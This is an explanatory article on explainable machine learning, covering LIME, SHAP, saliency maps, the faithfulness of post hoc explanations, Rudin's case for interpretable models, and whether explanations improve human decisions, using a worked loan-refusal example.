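# Whether explainable machine learning delivers transparency, and whether machines are held to a stricter standard than people

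## Opaque models and what explanations of them are meant to do

Explainable machine learning, also called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), is a field of research that develops ways to tell people why a model produced a particular output. Lenders, hospitals, employers and courts use models to score loan applications, scans, CVs and defendants, and many of these models are so complex that even their developers cannot trace how a particular case led to its score. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers disagree about how far XAI succeeds in explaining such models, and about whether machines should have to be so explainable when people explain their own decisions imperfectly.

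### One refusal, two decision-makers

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year. If a loan officer made the decision, the officer can explain it by saying that the income looked low for the repayments and the file showed a missed payment last spring. The applicant can follow that explanation and argue with it. If a model made the decision, the bank has only a score of 0.41 and a cutoff of 0.50 to hand. Both figures are correct, but the applicant can learn almost nothing from them about why the application scored below the cutoff.

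In the Harvard working paper *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez and Kortz (2017) define an explanation as a description, in terms a person can understand, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. They argue that a useful explanation answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a particular factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. The officer will readily answer the first, although Doshi-Velez and Kortz add that people are "notoriously inaccurate" when they give reasons after the fact. The second is easier to answer for the model, because the bank can run it again with an income of £45,000 and see the new score. The officer has already seen the file and can only guess whether a different income would have changed the decision.

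### Why full disclosure can leave a model opaque

A model here is a function that turns facts about a case, called features, into a score or a decision. In lending, the features might be income, missed payments and years at the current address. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, such as a loan applicant, a patient or a defendant. A very small lending model might work like a scorecard that gives one point for every £5,000 of yearly income, subtracts three for each payment missed in the past two years, and approves applicants who score at least six. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has missed one payment scores 6 − 3 = 3, so the bank refuses the loan.

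A person can choose the numbers in a scorecard by hand, but in machine learning a computer fits them to past data, a process called training. The bank supplies records of old loans, each with its features and whether it was repaid. The training program typically starts with arbitrary numbers, then repeatedly compares the model's predictions with what the borrowers did and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the errors. The final numbers are the ones that made the predictions fit, and nobody writes down a reason for any of them.

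A model is hard to understand when it has many parts that depend on one another. Training alone does not make it so, since a fitted scorecard with two numbers is as easy to read as a handwritten one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, point out that a modern model can contain millions of interdependent variables, and that it is extremely challenging to convey this to a layperson in a form that person could reason with. If the bank published every fitted number, the program that combines them and the training data, anyone with a computer could reproduce the 0.41 exactly. But the effect of any one number depends on a great many others, so a reader who went through them in turn would never arrive at anything like "the income was too low".

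Secrecy is a separate obstacle from complexity. Lenders want to protect trade secrets, and they worry that applicants who knew the details would game the system. Disclosing the details would end the secrecy, but the system would still be just as complex. Opacity covers both problems, since a decision process is opaque when people cannot find out or follow the actual grounds for its decisions.

### Transparency, explainability, interpretability

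The terms for the remedy are not settled. *AI RMF 1.0*, the voluntary risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "transparency" for what happened in the system, "explainability" for how the system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why it did so and what the output means to the user. For the refused loan, transparency would cover the fact that a model scored the application, which data it used, and whether an employee looked at the result. Explainability would cover how the model turned the file into a score of 0.41. Interpretability would cover what that score means, for instance that the bank expects too many borrowers with such files to default.

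Researchers do not keep to this scheme. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) drew on interviews in industry and academia. In 10 of 15 interviews, participants took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of any one output. That is closer to what NIST calls explainability. A survey of the field, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), reports that there is no universal consensus on the technical definitions and uses the two words interchangeably.

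There is a sharper distinction between two ways of making outputs understandable. One is to build an interpretable model, such as the scorecard or a short decision tree, that is simple enough for people to follow how it reaches its outputs without a second tool. The other is to produce a post hoc explanation of a finished model's output, using a separate procedure that approximates or probes the model. In *Position*, a paper on the state of explainability research, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) prefer interpretable models where feasible. But they note that nobody knows how to build many modern models that way, including large language models, so post hoc methods are often the only tools available.

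Two kinds of post hoc explanation dominate debates about decisions like the loan. A feature attribution gives each feature, such as the income or the missed payment, a number for its share in one output. A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the case that would have changed the decision. In the standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is told that £45,000 would have secured the loan. That income would also have been enough on the scorecard above, since 9 − 3 = 6. But the applicant would also have reached six points with the original £30,000 and no missed payment. Both counterfactuals are true, so an applicant who hears only one has an incomplete explanation. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest that several diverse counterfactuals will often help more than the single closest one.

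### From expert systems to DARPA

The demand for explanations of AI systems predates today's opaque models. In the early 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on infections and antibiotics. It was an expert system, meaning that it applied if-then rules drawn from human experts. According to the project's own history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the first explanation feature was a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe added a RULE command that displayed, in program code, the rule behind the question MYCIN was asking, and the team then realised that an English version would be useful to a doctor.

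In 1973 Gorry, who had worked on a kidney-disease program at M.I.T., argued that experts could use and improve such programs directly only if the programs gave reasons a physician could understand, so that the physician could correct a faulty step. The MYCIN team adopted this idea. Randy Davis replaced the RULE command with WHY, which a user could type repeatedly to move from the current question up to the program's overall goal. He also added HOW, which let the user move down the other branches of the reasoning.

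Doctors seemed to want explanations more than they wanted accuracy. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, a survey first published in 1981, Teach and Shortliffe had 146 physicians rate 15 possible demands on a consultation program from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its advice came first, at 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth, at −0.45. The sample leaned towards doctors interested in computing, because 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing and only 61 of the 149 others approached returned the questionnaire. This may not matter much, since ratings on this scale did not differ noticeably between subgroups. A larger limitation is that the survey measured what doctors asked for, and they could be wrong about what would improve their decisions.

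Unlike most later explanations, MYCIN's were known to be accurate, because they showed the rule the program had applied. But they gave no reason for the rule. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of this literature, gives the example of a rule that an infection may be fungal if the patient lives in the San Joaquin Valley. MYCIN contained nothing about how living there leads to infection. William Swartout's XPLAIN (1983) was among the first systems to separate an explanation of what a program did from a justification based on background medical knowledge. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas later examined the gap between the two in machine learning. The 2019 review also warns that justifications can deceive. An assurance that the country's best physicians contributed to a system may persuade a doctor to adopt it while teaching the doctor nothing about where it fails.

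By the mid-1980s, researchers had concluded that listing a program's inner steps often did not tell users what they wanted to know. They turned to systems, many of them tutoring programs, that took account of the user's knowledge and goals. Work on explanation then declined. It revived in the 2010s because trained models, which have no rules to print, had overtaken systems built on hand-written rules.

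In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year programme on explainable AI. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, say it aimed to enable end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Their premise was that the best-performing models are often the least explainable, which they illustrate with a graph they call notional. Eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth worked on the psychology of explanation. The evaluation plan compared people who did a task with explanations, partial explanations or no explanations. During the same years European lawyers, who were concerned with the people subject to a decision, were arguing over whether new data-protection law contained a "right to explanation".

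### What people want explanations for

These groups used the same term to ask for different things. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) found that almost none of the papers it covered fully agreed on what an explainable model should achieve. A technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), lists separately the objectives of users, developers, auditors, regulators and the subjects of decisions. Five goals cover most of what the parties have claimed or requested.

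Developers want **a true account of the output** first, because an engineer who suspects that the lending model relies on the wrong feature needs to know which features it used. The technical term is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify the claims of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a user study. Practice seems less rigorous, since 23.5% of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

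The MYCIN team and DARPA wanted explanations to help **the people who use a model make better decisions**. A loan officer who sees the model's score should follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Many researchers write about trust instead, and 58.8% of the practitioners in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues named enhancing trust as a goal. Trust is a poor substitute because an explanation that made the officer more confident in right and wrong scores alike would make some decisions worse.

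Wachter and colleagues proposed that explanations should show people what they could change to get a different result in future, which is usually called recourse. Its defenders link it to people's ability to plan their lives. For example, a loan applicant who knows that an income of £45,000 or a clean payment record would be enough can work towards either. Recourse requires information about something the person can change, so even a true counterfactual about an applicant's age would be useless.

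**Grounds for contesting a decision.** Lawyers pressed for explanations that give people these grounds, and Wachter and colleagues list this as a separate aim. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as the provision of enough information for a decision subject to demand that a decision be revoked. Unlike recourse, which is meant to help with the next application, contesting challenges a decision already made. The person contesting it believes it is wrong, whereas a person who seeks recourse, as *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) puts it, takes the model's decision to be correct and tries to meet its terms. Suppose the missed payment in the file belonged to someone else with the same name. "You needed £45,000" would still be a true statement about the model, but it would lead the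 applicant to try to earn more money when they should have complained.

Explanations can also give people a basis for judging whether the decision rule is defensible, which means examining the model as a whole and its use on everyone who applies. Legal and ethical scholars have asked for such explanations to check that decisions are lawful and free of discrimination, and public bodies need them to show citizens that they exercise power legitimately. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of public-sector AI, finds that explanations should let people assess both a single decision and whether the authority should run the system at all, so that they can challenge the system collectively if the policy behind it is unfair. Huang and Grote assign most of the work of justification to experts, since ordinary applicants cannot test a model's reliability. In their view, developers and institutions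 must show that the model is sound, while an applicant who contests a refusal only has to find the error.

### Two questions

An explanation can meet one of these goals and fail to meet another. A perfectly faithful account of the lending model might be too long for the officer to use, and a useful counterfactual might leave the applicant unable to tell that the bank had the wrong file. Separate evidence is therefore needed that an explanation meets each goal, and user satisfaction is not enough to show that it meets any of them.

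Nobody expects people to explain every decision they make, because explaining takes time. Doshi-Velez and Kortz observe that newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while experienced doctors mostly do not. They argue that society tends to demand an explanation when a decision affects someone else, when knowing that it was mistaken would be useful, and when there is reason to suspect a mistake, for example because a lender refused a loan without checking the credit report. In 2017 they recommended that AI systems should, for now, meet a standard similar to the one for people. Two years later, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that many demands on machines go beyond that and amount to a double standard, because they require more transparency from a machine than from a person making the same decision, without a difference that justifies it. The dispute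 depends partly on facts about people, beginning with whether the reasons a loan officer gives for refusing a loan are the ones that led to the refusal.

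## Whether explanations are true to the model

A loan officer may refuse an application and give reasons that played no part in the decision, and a post hoc explanation can be wrong about a model in the same way. The model's explanation is easier to check than the officer's, because researchers can rerun the model on altered applications and compare the results with the explanation. Most of these checks have tested feature attributions, which 70.6% of the practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues had used.

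### How LIME and Shapley values work

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple model to an opaque one in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, demonstrated it on models that classify text and images, but it also works on a loan file. The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the application as a list of items that are present or absent, such as a missed payment.
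2. Create many variants of the application by removing items at random.
3. Run the opaque model on every variant and record its output.
4. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the more the variant resembles the original application.
5. Fit a linear model, which adds up a fixed number of points for each item present, to the recorded outputs, and allow it only a few items.

The points in the linear model are the explanation. Among the simple models g that it considers, LIME chooses the one that makes this sum smallest:

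L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model and x is the application. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is, for instance by counting the items it uses. For a linear explanation, L adds up the weighted squared errors over all the variants z:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The weight πₓ(z) shrinks as z gets further from x, so the explanation can fit well around one applicant and badly around others.

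Ribeiro and colleagues showed that LIME can expose a bad model. They trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right about 94% of posts outside its training data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. An engineer who learned this would know not to expect 94% accuracy on posts from elsewhere. But Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested estimating how well the explanation fits and showing users the estimate.

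SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule from game theory. The Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP the players are features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its output for a reference, which in practice is usually an average over past cases. To find the share of one feature, start from the reference and switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time. Note how much the output changes when the feature in question is switched. Then repeat this for every possible order and take the average. As a formula, the share of feature i is

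φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where F is the set of all features and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. The term v(S) is the output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

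Lundberg and Lee proved that among attributions that add up points in this way, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the shares add up to the output, an absent feature gets a share of zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also noted that LIME's weights and other settings were chosen heuristically and can lead it to violate these conditions. SHAP therefore has a stronger mathematical justification than LIME. But none of the three conditions guarantees that an applicant can tell from a feature's share what would happen if that feature changed.

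### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose an applicant has two flags on file, a missed payment and high debt, and the reference applicant has neither. Model 1 refuses an application only if both flags are present. Model 2 refuses if either is present. If a refusal counts as 100 points and an approval as 0, the two models give these outputs:

| Flags present | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
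| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payment only | 0 | 100 |
| High debt only | 0 | 100 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

A feature's Shapley value here is its average effect over the two orders in which the two features can be added. Under Model 1, the missed payment adds 0 points if it comes first (0 − 0) and 100 if it comes second (100 − 0), so its Shapley value is (0 + 100) / 2 = 50. Under Model 2, it adds 100 points if it comes first (100 − 0) and 0 if it comes second (100 − 100), so its Shapley value is also 50. The calculations for high debt are the same, so each flag gets 50 points of a 100-point refusal under both models.

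Yet clearing one flag would get the applicant the loan under Model 1 but not under Model 2. The Shapley values divide up the refusal exactly as the formula requires, but they don't show what the applicant would have to change to get the loan, which is what an applicant would most likely ask.

Removing one flag at a time does distinguish the two models. Under Model 1, removing either flag lowers the output from 100 to 0, so each flag gets 100. Under Model 2, removing either flag leaves the output at 100, so each gets 0. The drawback is that these scores add up to 200 for Model 1 and 0 for Model 2, instead of 100. Someone who saw two zeros for Model 2 might conclude that the flags had no effect, when they were the reason the loan was refused. The bank would have to remove both flags together to find that out.

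LIME can give either result, depending on its weights. If it scores each of the four combinations once and weights them equally, the best linear fit gives each flag 50 points under both models. If the weight is divided by four for each flag removed, the fit gives each flag 80 points under Model 1 and 20 under Model 2. With even steeper weights, the points approach 100 under Model 1 and 0 under Model 2, the same result as removing one flag at a time. So an applicant could receive different explanations of the same refusal if an engineer changed the weights.

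### Saliency maps that ignored the model

An attribution for an image model is usually a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the output. People used to judge these maps largely by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether the maps depended on the model at all.

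In one test, they replaced the fitted numbers in a neural network with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects the network should change. In the other test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network to memorise the wrong labels. The network reached more than 95% accuracy on those images but did no better than chance on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

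Plain gradient maps, which show how much the output would respond to a slight change in each pixel, passed both tests, as did a method called GradCAM. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Results were mixed for two other methods, Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but no longer agreed with the originals about which pixels counted for the output and which against it. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no model and no training data. Its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps, so a sensible-looking map is poor evidence of faithfulness.

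A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that whether a method passes the randomisation test depends on the data. Guided Backpropagation also passed when the test used images composed so that only one of several objects determined the label. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports that the maps of a new image classifier change a great deal when its weights are randomised. Passing the test is a minimum requirement, since a map could change with the model and still highlight the wrong pixels.

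Even when a map highlights the right pixels, it shows only which part of the picture the network uses, not how the network uses it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a photograph of a dog, where the map of the evidence for a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence for a transverse flute.

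### When methods disagree

Someone given two conflicting explanations of the same refusal needs a way to choose between them. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often run into such conflicts. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

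Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One covered 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for several defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods generally disagreed more on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty features each. For news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME's and SHAP's rankings of image patches had a correlation of about 0.90, while two gradient methods' rankings of single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

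In a final study, data scientists and academic researchers saw pairs of conflicting explanations and had to say which they would rely on. In 86% of responses they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Disagreement does not prove that any of the methods is unfaithful. Under Model 1, a Shapley value of 50 and a one-at-a-time value of 100 are both correct answers to different questions. However, people in the study mostly did not choose a method by the question they wanted answered. Agreement between methods is also little evidence that they are faithful. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less about them, which would reduce some confusion for practitioners. But SHAP and equally weighted LIME already agree perfectly about the two flags, and an applicant who saw both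 would still not know whether clearing one flag was enough.

### What an attribution can and cannot reveal

The two-flag problem is one case of a more general problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied attributions that are complete and linear. An attribution is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average reference output. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

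Suppose a user wants to learn from such an attribution whether a somewhat higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a sufficiently rich class of models, the user can't be sure of doing better than a coin toss, however they read the attribution. The chance of a right answer when higher income raises the score and the chance when it lowers the score, each for the least favourable model, add up to at most 1, as they do for a coin toss.

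The proof relies on the reference cases, which may be nothing like the applicant. One can give the attribution any value by changing how the model behaves far from the applicant, while leaving its behaviour nearby unchanged. Two models can therefore have identical attributions even if a higher income helps this applicant in one and hurts in the other. So income can have a positive share when earning more would not raise the score, and a share of zero when income does make a difference.

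This is a worst-case result for features that can take many values, such as income. The yes-or-no flags above illustrate the problem, but the theorem does not cover them. It also does not establish whether ordinary training produces the unfavourable models, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets, one of them about credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each and tested whether attributions could show which way to move a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular tasks but failed on others, and every method was near chance on images. These results are evidence that the problem also arises in practice, although the tabular networks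 were small.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a bleaker conclusion with a different argument. It proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions if just one group of features is correlated, and it proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead. For Model 1, a group attribution could give all 100 points to the pair of flags, which would be closer to how that model works than giving each flag 50.

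Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model, then running it enough times to find out. One of their examples tests whether a 5% change in any of ten features would move the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot jump too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A bank can run this test on its own model, but an applicant usually cannot and has to rely on the bank's explanation.

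Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, examine what that recipient can learn. They start with every model that the recipient thinks possible and that gives the known output for this case. They count an explanation as informative if it rules out enough of these models to leave fewer possible patterns of predictions for other cases. In the two-flag example, suppose the applicant knows that the model uses only these flags, refuses when both are present and approves when neither is. Four models fit: refuse for both flags only, refuse for either, refuse for a missed payment alone, and refuse for high debt alone. A 50–50 split rules out the two models that look at a single flag, for which the split would have been 100 to 0. The explanation is therefore informative, even though it cannot separate Model 1 from Model 2.

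This works because the applicant knew beforehand that the model was simple. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP explanations are uninformative, by their definition, if the model could be a decision tree of any size, but informative if it must be a shallow tree. Gradient and counterfactual explanations are also uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is a smooth function, and no finite number of them helps. The results apply to tabular data, which most lending models use. Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations should come with further information, for example about how stable the model's outputs are. This information must be trustworthy, because a model's owner can make its explanations look innocent.

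Practice has not caught up with these findings. Practitioners in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues named 16 different attribution techniques. Asked why they chose a method, 52.9% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, and only 29.4% cited rigorous research. In addition, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. In the accompanying literature survey, 77% of papers proposed a new method, while 11% formally defined what the explanation should achieve. Moshkovitz and colleagues want the field to put more of its effort into definitions and tests and less into ad hoc methods, though they do not ask it to pause method development. They regard faithfulness as necessary in most cases but not sufficient, because a correct explanation may be too coarse to be useful.

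In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose giving up post hoc explanation as a way to win users' trust. They would keep the tools for debugging, but have experts check a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes. These checks could show that a lending model is usually right about who will default, but they would not tell an applicant why the bank refused the loan. The proposal therefore replaces the goal of explaining decisions with that of verifying them.

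### Whether an explanation has to be wrong

Rudin's main objection is to explaining one model with another at all, so better methods would not resolve it. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and a bank could use the explanation to make its decisions and discard the original. So if a model still needs a separate explanation, that explanation must differ from the model in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a loan applicant cannot tell which group their case belongs to.

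Rudin adds that even an explanation that matched a model's outputs might not be true to the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race as well. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only those two factors. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS uses only those two. The explanation "The score was high because the defendant is black" might then fit the scores well and still be false about how COMPAS computes them. Rudin would rather call such accounts "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

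The argument from perfect agreement is sound for explanations that try to reproduce a whole model, but it does not show that every statement about an opaque model is false. "Clearing either flag would have won you this loan" is exactly true of Model 1, though it does not cover how Model 1 treats other applicants. Rudin has shown that an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out or get something wrong. How much this matters depends on whether the recipient needs the missing part and can tell that it is missing.

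Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, apply a similar criticism to law. Lawmakers want to know why a system decided as it did. Canada's Bill C-27 of 2022, for example, would have required organisations to give "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". According to Babic and Cohen, methods such as LIME supply a rationalisation that is merely consistent with the prediction, which makes the explanations "insincere-by-design". They describe an imaginary law school that uses a neural network to admit students by test score and college grades. The network's boundary between admission and rejection is a curve, which a straight line approximates well for average applicants. An applicant with a very high test score of 175 who relied on that line would think a grade average of about 3.0 was enough, when the network requires at least 3.4.

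LIME normally fits a new line around each applicant instead of using one for everyone. Babic and Cohen anticipate this objection and reply that fitting separate lines makes matters worse. They argue that if the stated reason changes from person to person, it was never the real reason. Their example is someone who turns down a man for being under six feet tall and soon afterwards goes out with a man of 5′8″.

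This reply is too hasty. Under Model 2, an applicant whose only flag is a missed payment can get the loan by clearing it, but an applicant with both flags cannot. They should get different explanations, and both can be true of the same unchanging model. Babic and Cohen make a stronger point when they note that a single applicant can receive several explanations. If LIME gives the missed payment 50 points with one setting and 80 with another, a bank legally required to state the "principal factors" is free to choose the setting.

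The philosopher Will Fleisher defends post hoc explanations by comparing them with scientific models. Physicists often calculate how an object falls as if there were no air, and the calculation helps people understand the fall even though the assumption is false. Philosophers call such a deliberate distortion an idealisation. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) argues that an explanation can give adequate understanding of an opaque model without matching it perfectly or computing its outputs in a similar way. The related conference abstract *Idealization and Explainable AI* proposes that a good explanation enables the people concerned to understand why the system made a decision. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) likewise replies to Rudin that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth.

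The comparison shows that an inaccurate explanation can still be useful. It also suggests that whether an inaccuracy is defensible depends on how the explanation is used. Physicists know that they can ignore air resistance for a dropped stone but not for a feather. Shapley values of 50 and 50 ignore the way the two flags combine. That is harmless if a developer wants to know whether the model uses debt at all, but not if an applicant wants to know whether paying off the debt would be enough. Experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that attributions often fail on this sort of question, and most people who receive one cannot tell when it has failed. Sullivan accepts that idealisations need to be distinguished from deceptive explanations.

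So Fleisher's defence works for an explanation if the person giving it knows where the simplification fails and tells the recipient. Such an explanation would not be insincere, which also answers part of Babic and Cohen's charge. LIME partly meets this condition by estimating its own fit, but an attribution given only as a list of numbers does not meet it.

### Whether interpretable models cost accuracy

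Rudin's alternative is to use an interpretable model from the start, so that the model is its own explanation. The usual objection is that this sacrifices accuracy. Lundberg and Lee assume that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, and DARPA's programme rested on a similar premise. Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy must be traded for interpretability, and points out that the graph DARPA used to illustrate the trade-off was not based on data.

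The evidence for Rudin's view is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as a defendant's age or an applicant's income. COMPAS uses more than 130 items of information, but Rudin reports that a model with three if-then rules, which considers only age and the number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest equally well. Standard machine-learning methods were also about as accurate as interpretable ones at predicting re-arrest, across many definitions of the outcome and many types of crime, which suggests that the result isn't simply due to COMPAS being a weak competitor. Using many items also makes data-entry errors more likely. If clerks mistyped 1% of the items, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires would contain at least one error.

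Rudin also draws on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, which helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen. The team's most accurate models were ultimately simple ones. A comparison that runs every algorithm once on the same finished dataset would miss these gains. But much of this evidence comes from problems that Rudin chose to work on. In 2018, Rudin allowed that some high-stakes decision might require an opaque model, but reported never having met one in healthcare, criminal justice, energy or finance.

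Babic and Cohen share Rudin's preference for interpretable models over post hoc explanations but believe the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is sometimes real, especially in medicine. In their law school example, the linear model misclassifies 9 of 150 applicants and the neural network 6. They invented the data, so the example illustrates the trade-off but is not evidence of how common it is. They argue that lawmakers should face the choice openly and accept some loss of accuracy where reasons matter enough.

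A lender can find out whether it needs an opaque model by building one alongside an interpretable scorecard and comparing them on its own records. If the scorecard does as well, the lender has little reason beyond commercial secrecy to prefer the opaque model. Rudin considers secrecy a serious obstacle, since a company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers could work out the scores themselves. The comparison is harder for images and text. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and argues only that some forms of interpretability can be built into such networks without loss. Moshkovitz, Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2026 that many modern models have no known interpretable design. A hospital that uses a large neural network to read scans may therefore have no interpretable model to compare it with, and would have to test any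 explanation of the network's outputs against the network itself.

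## Whether explanations lead to better decisions than accuracy alone

A hospital that can't replace its opaque model or be sure of the explanations might argue that it needs to do neither. If the model is right often enough, patients may be better off when doctors follow it, even if no one understands it.

### The case for accuracy alone

Doctors often don't know what causes a disease or why a treatment works, but they use the treatment because the evidence shows that it does. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that, under these conditions, a hospital will harm patients if it prefers a less accurate model because it is easier to explain. Suppose an opaque model misses 5 of every 100 tumours and an interpretable one misses 8. If the hospital chose the interpretable model, three more patients would miss a timely diagnosis. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) sets out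 London's argument together with two related ones.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) base this view on a theory of knowledge they call computational reliabilism. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. On their account, a doctor can be justified in trusting a model's recommended dose of chemotherapy because the model is reliable, even if nobody can explain how it calculated the dose.

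Besides a good test score, they require that experts have reason to think the model's outputs are reliable indicators for the decision at hand. A model that scored people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail this condition even if it tested well, because experts do not regard facial structure as an indicator of crime. But this requirement brings back some of the need for explanation. For example, no expert could have objected to the reliance of Ribeiro and colleagues' text classifier on the word "Posting" before LIME revealed it.

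Krishnan (2020) considers each supposed purpose of explanations separately. One is to justify a decision-maker in accepting a model's output, and Krishnan again argues that reliability is enough. Another is to prevent discrimination. A bank can check for discrimination by comparing the model's decisions and errors across groups of applicants, and engineers have ways to reduce the differences without an interpretable model. Krishnan also asks how people should combine their own judgment with the model's output, and suggests that knowing which features the model used is sufficient.

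Buijsman reads all three arguments as appeals to outcomes. They resemble the common argument that a criminal trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough.

### The person between the model and the outcome

In reply, Buijsman agrees that outcomes are what matter but denies that a model's accuracy alone determines them. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If a loan officer decides after seeing the model's score, the bank's results depend on how the officer uses it.

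What the bank needs from the officer is appropriate reliance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure it by asking people to decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. They leave out cases in which the advice agrees with the first decision, since these do not reveal whom the person relied on. Four outcomes remain:

| | Officer was wrong, model is right | Officer was right, model is wrong |
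|---|---|---|
| **Officer switches to the model's answer** | Correct reliance on the model | Overreliance |
| **Officer keeps the first answer** | Underreliance | Correct self-reliance |

For example, a loan officer relies on the model too little by sticking with a plan to refuse a reliable borrower after the model recommends approval, and too much by dropping a plan to approve that borrower because of a mistaken low score.

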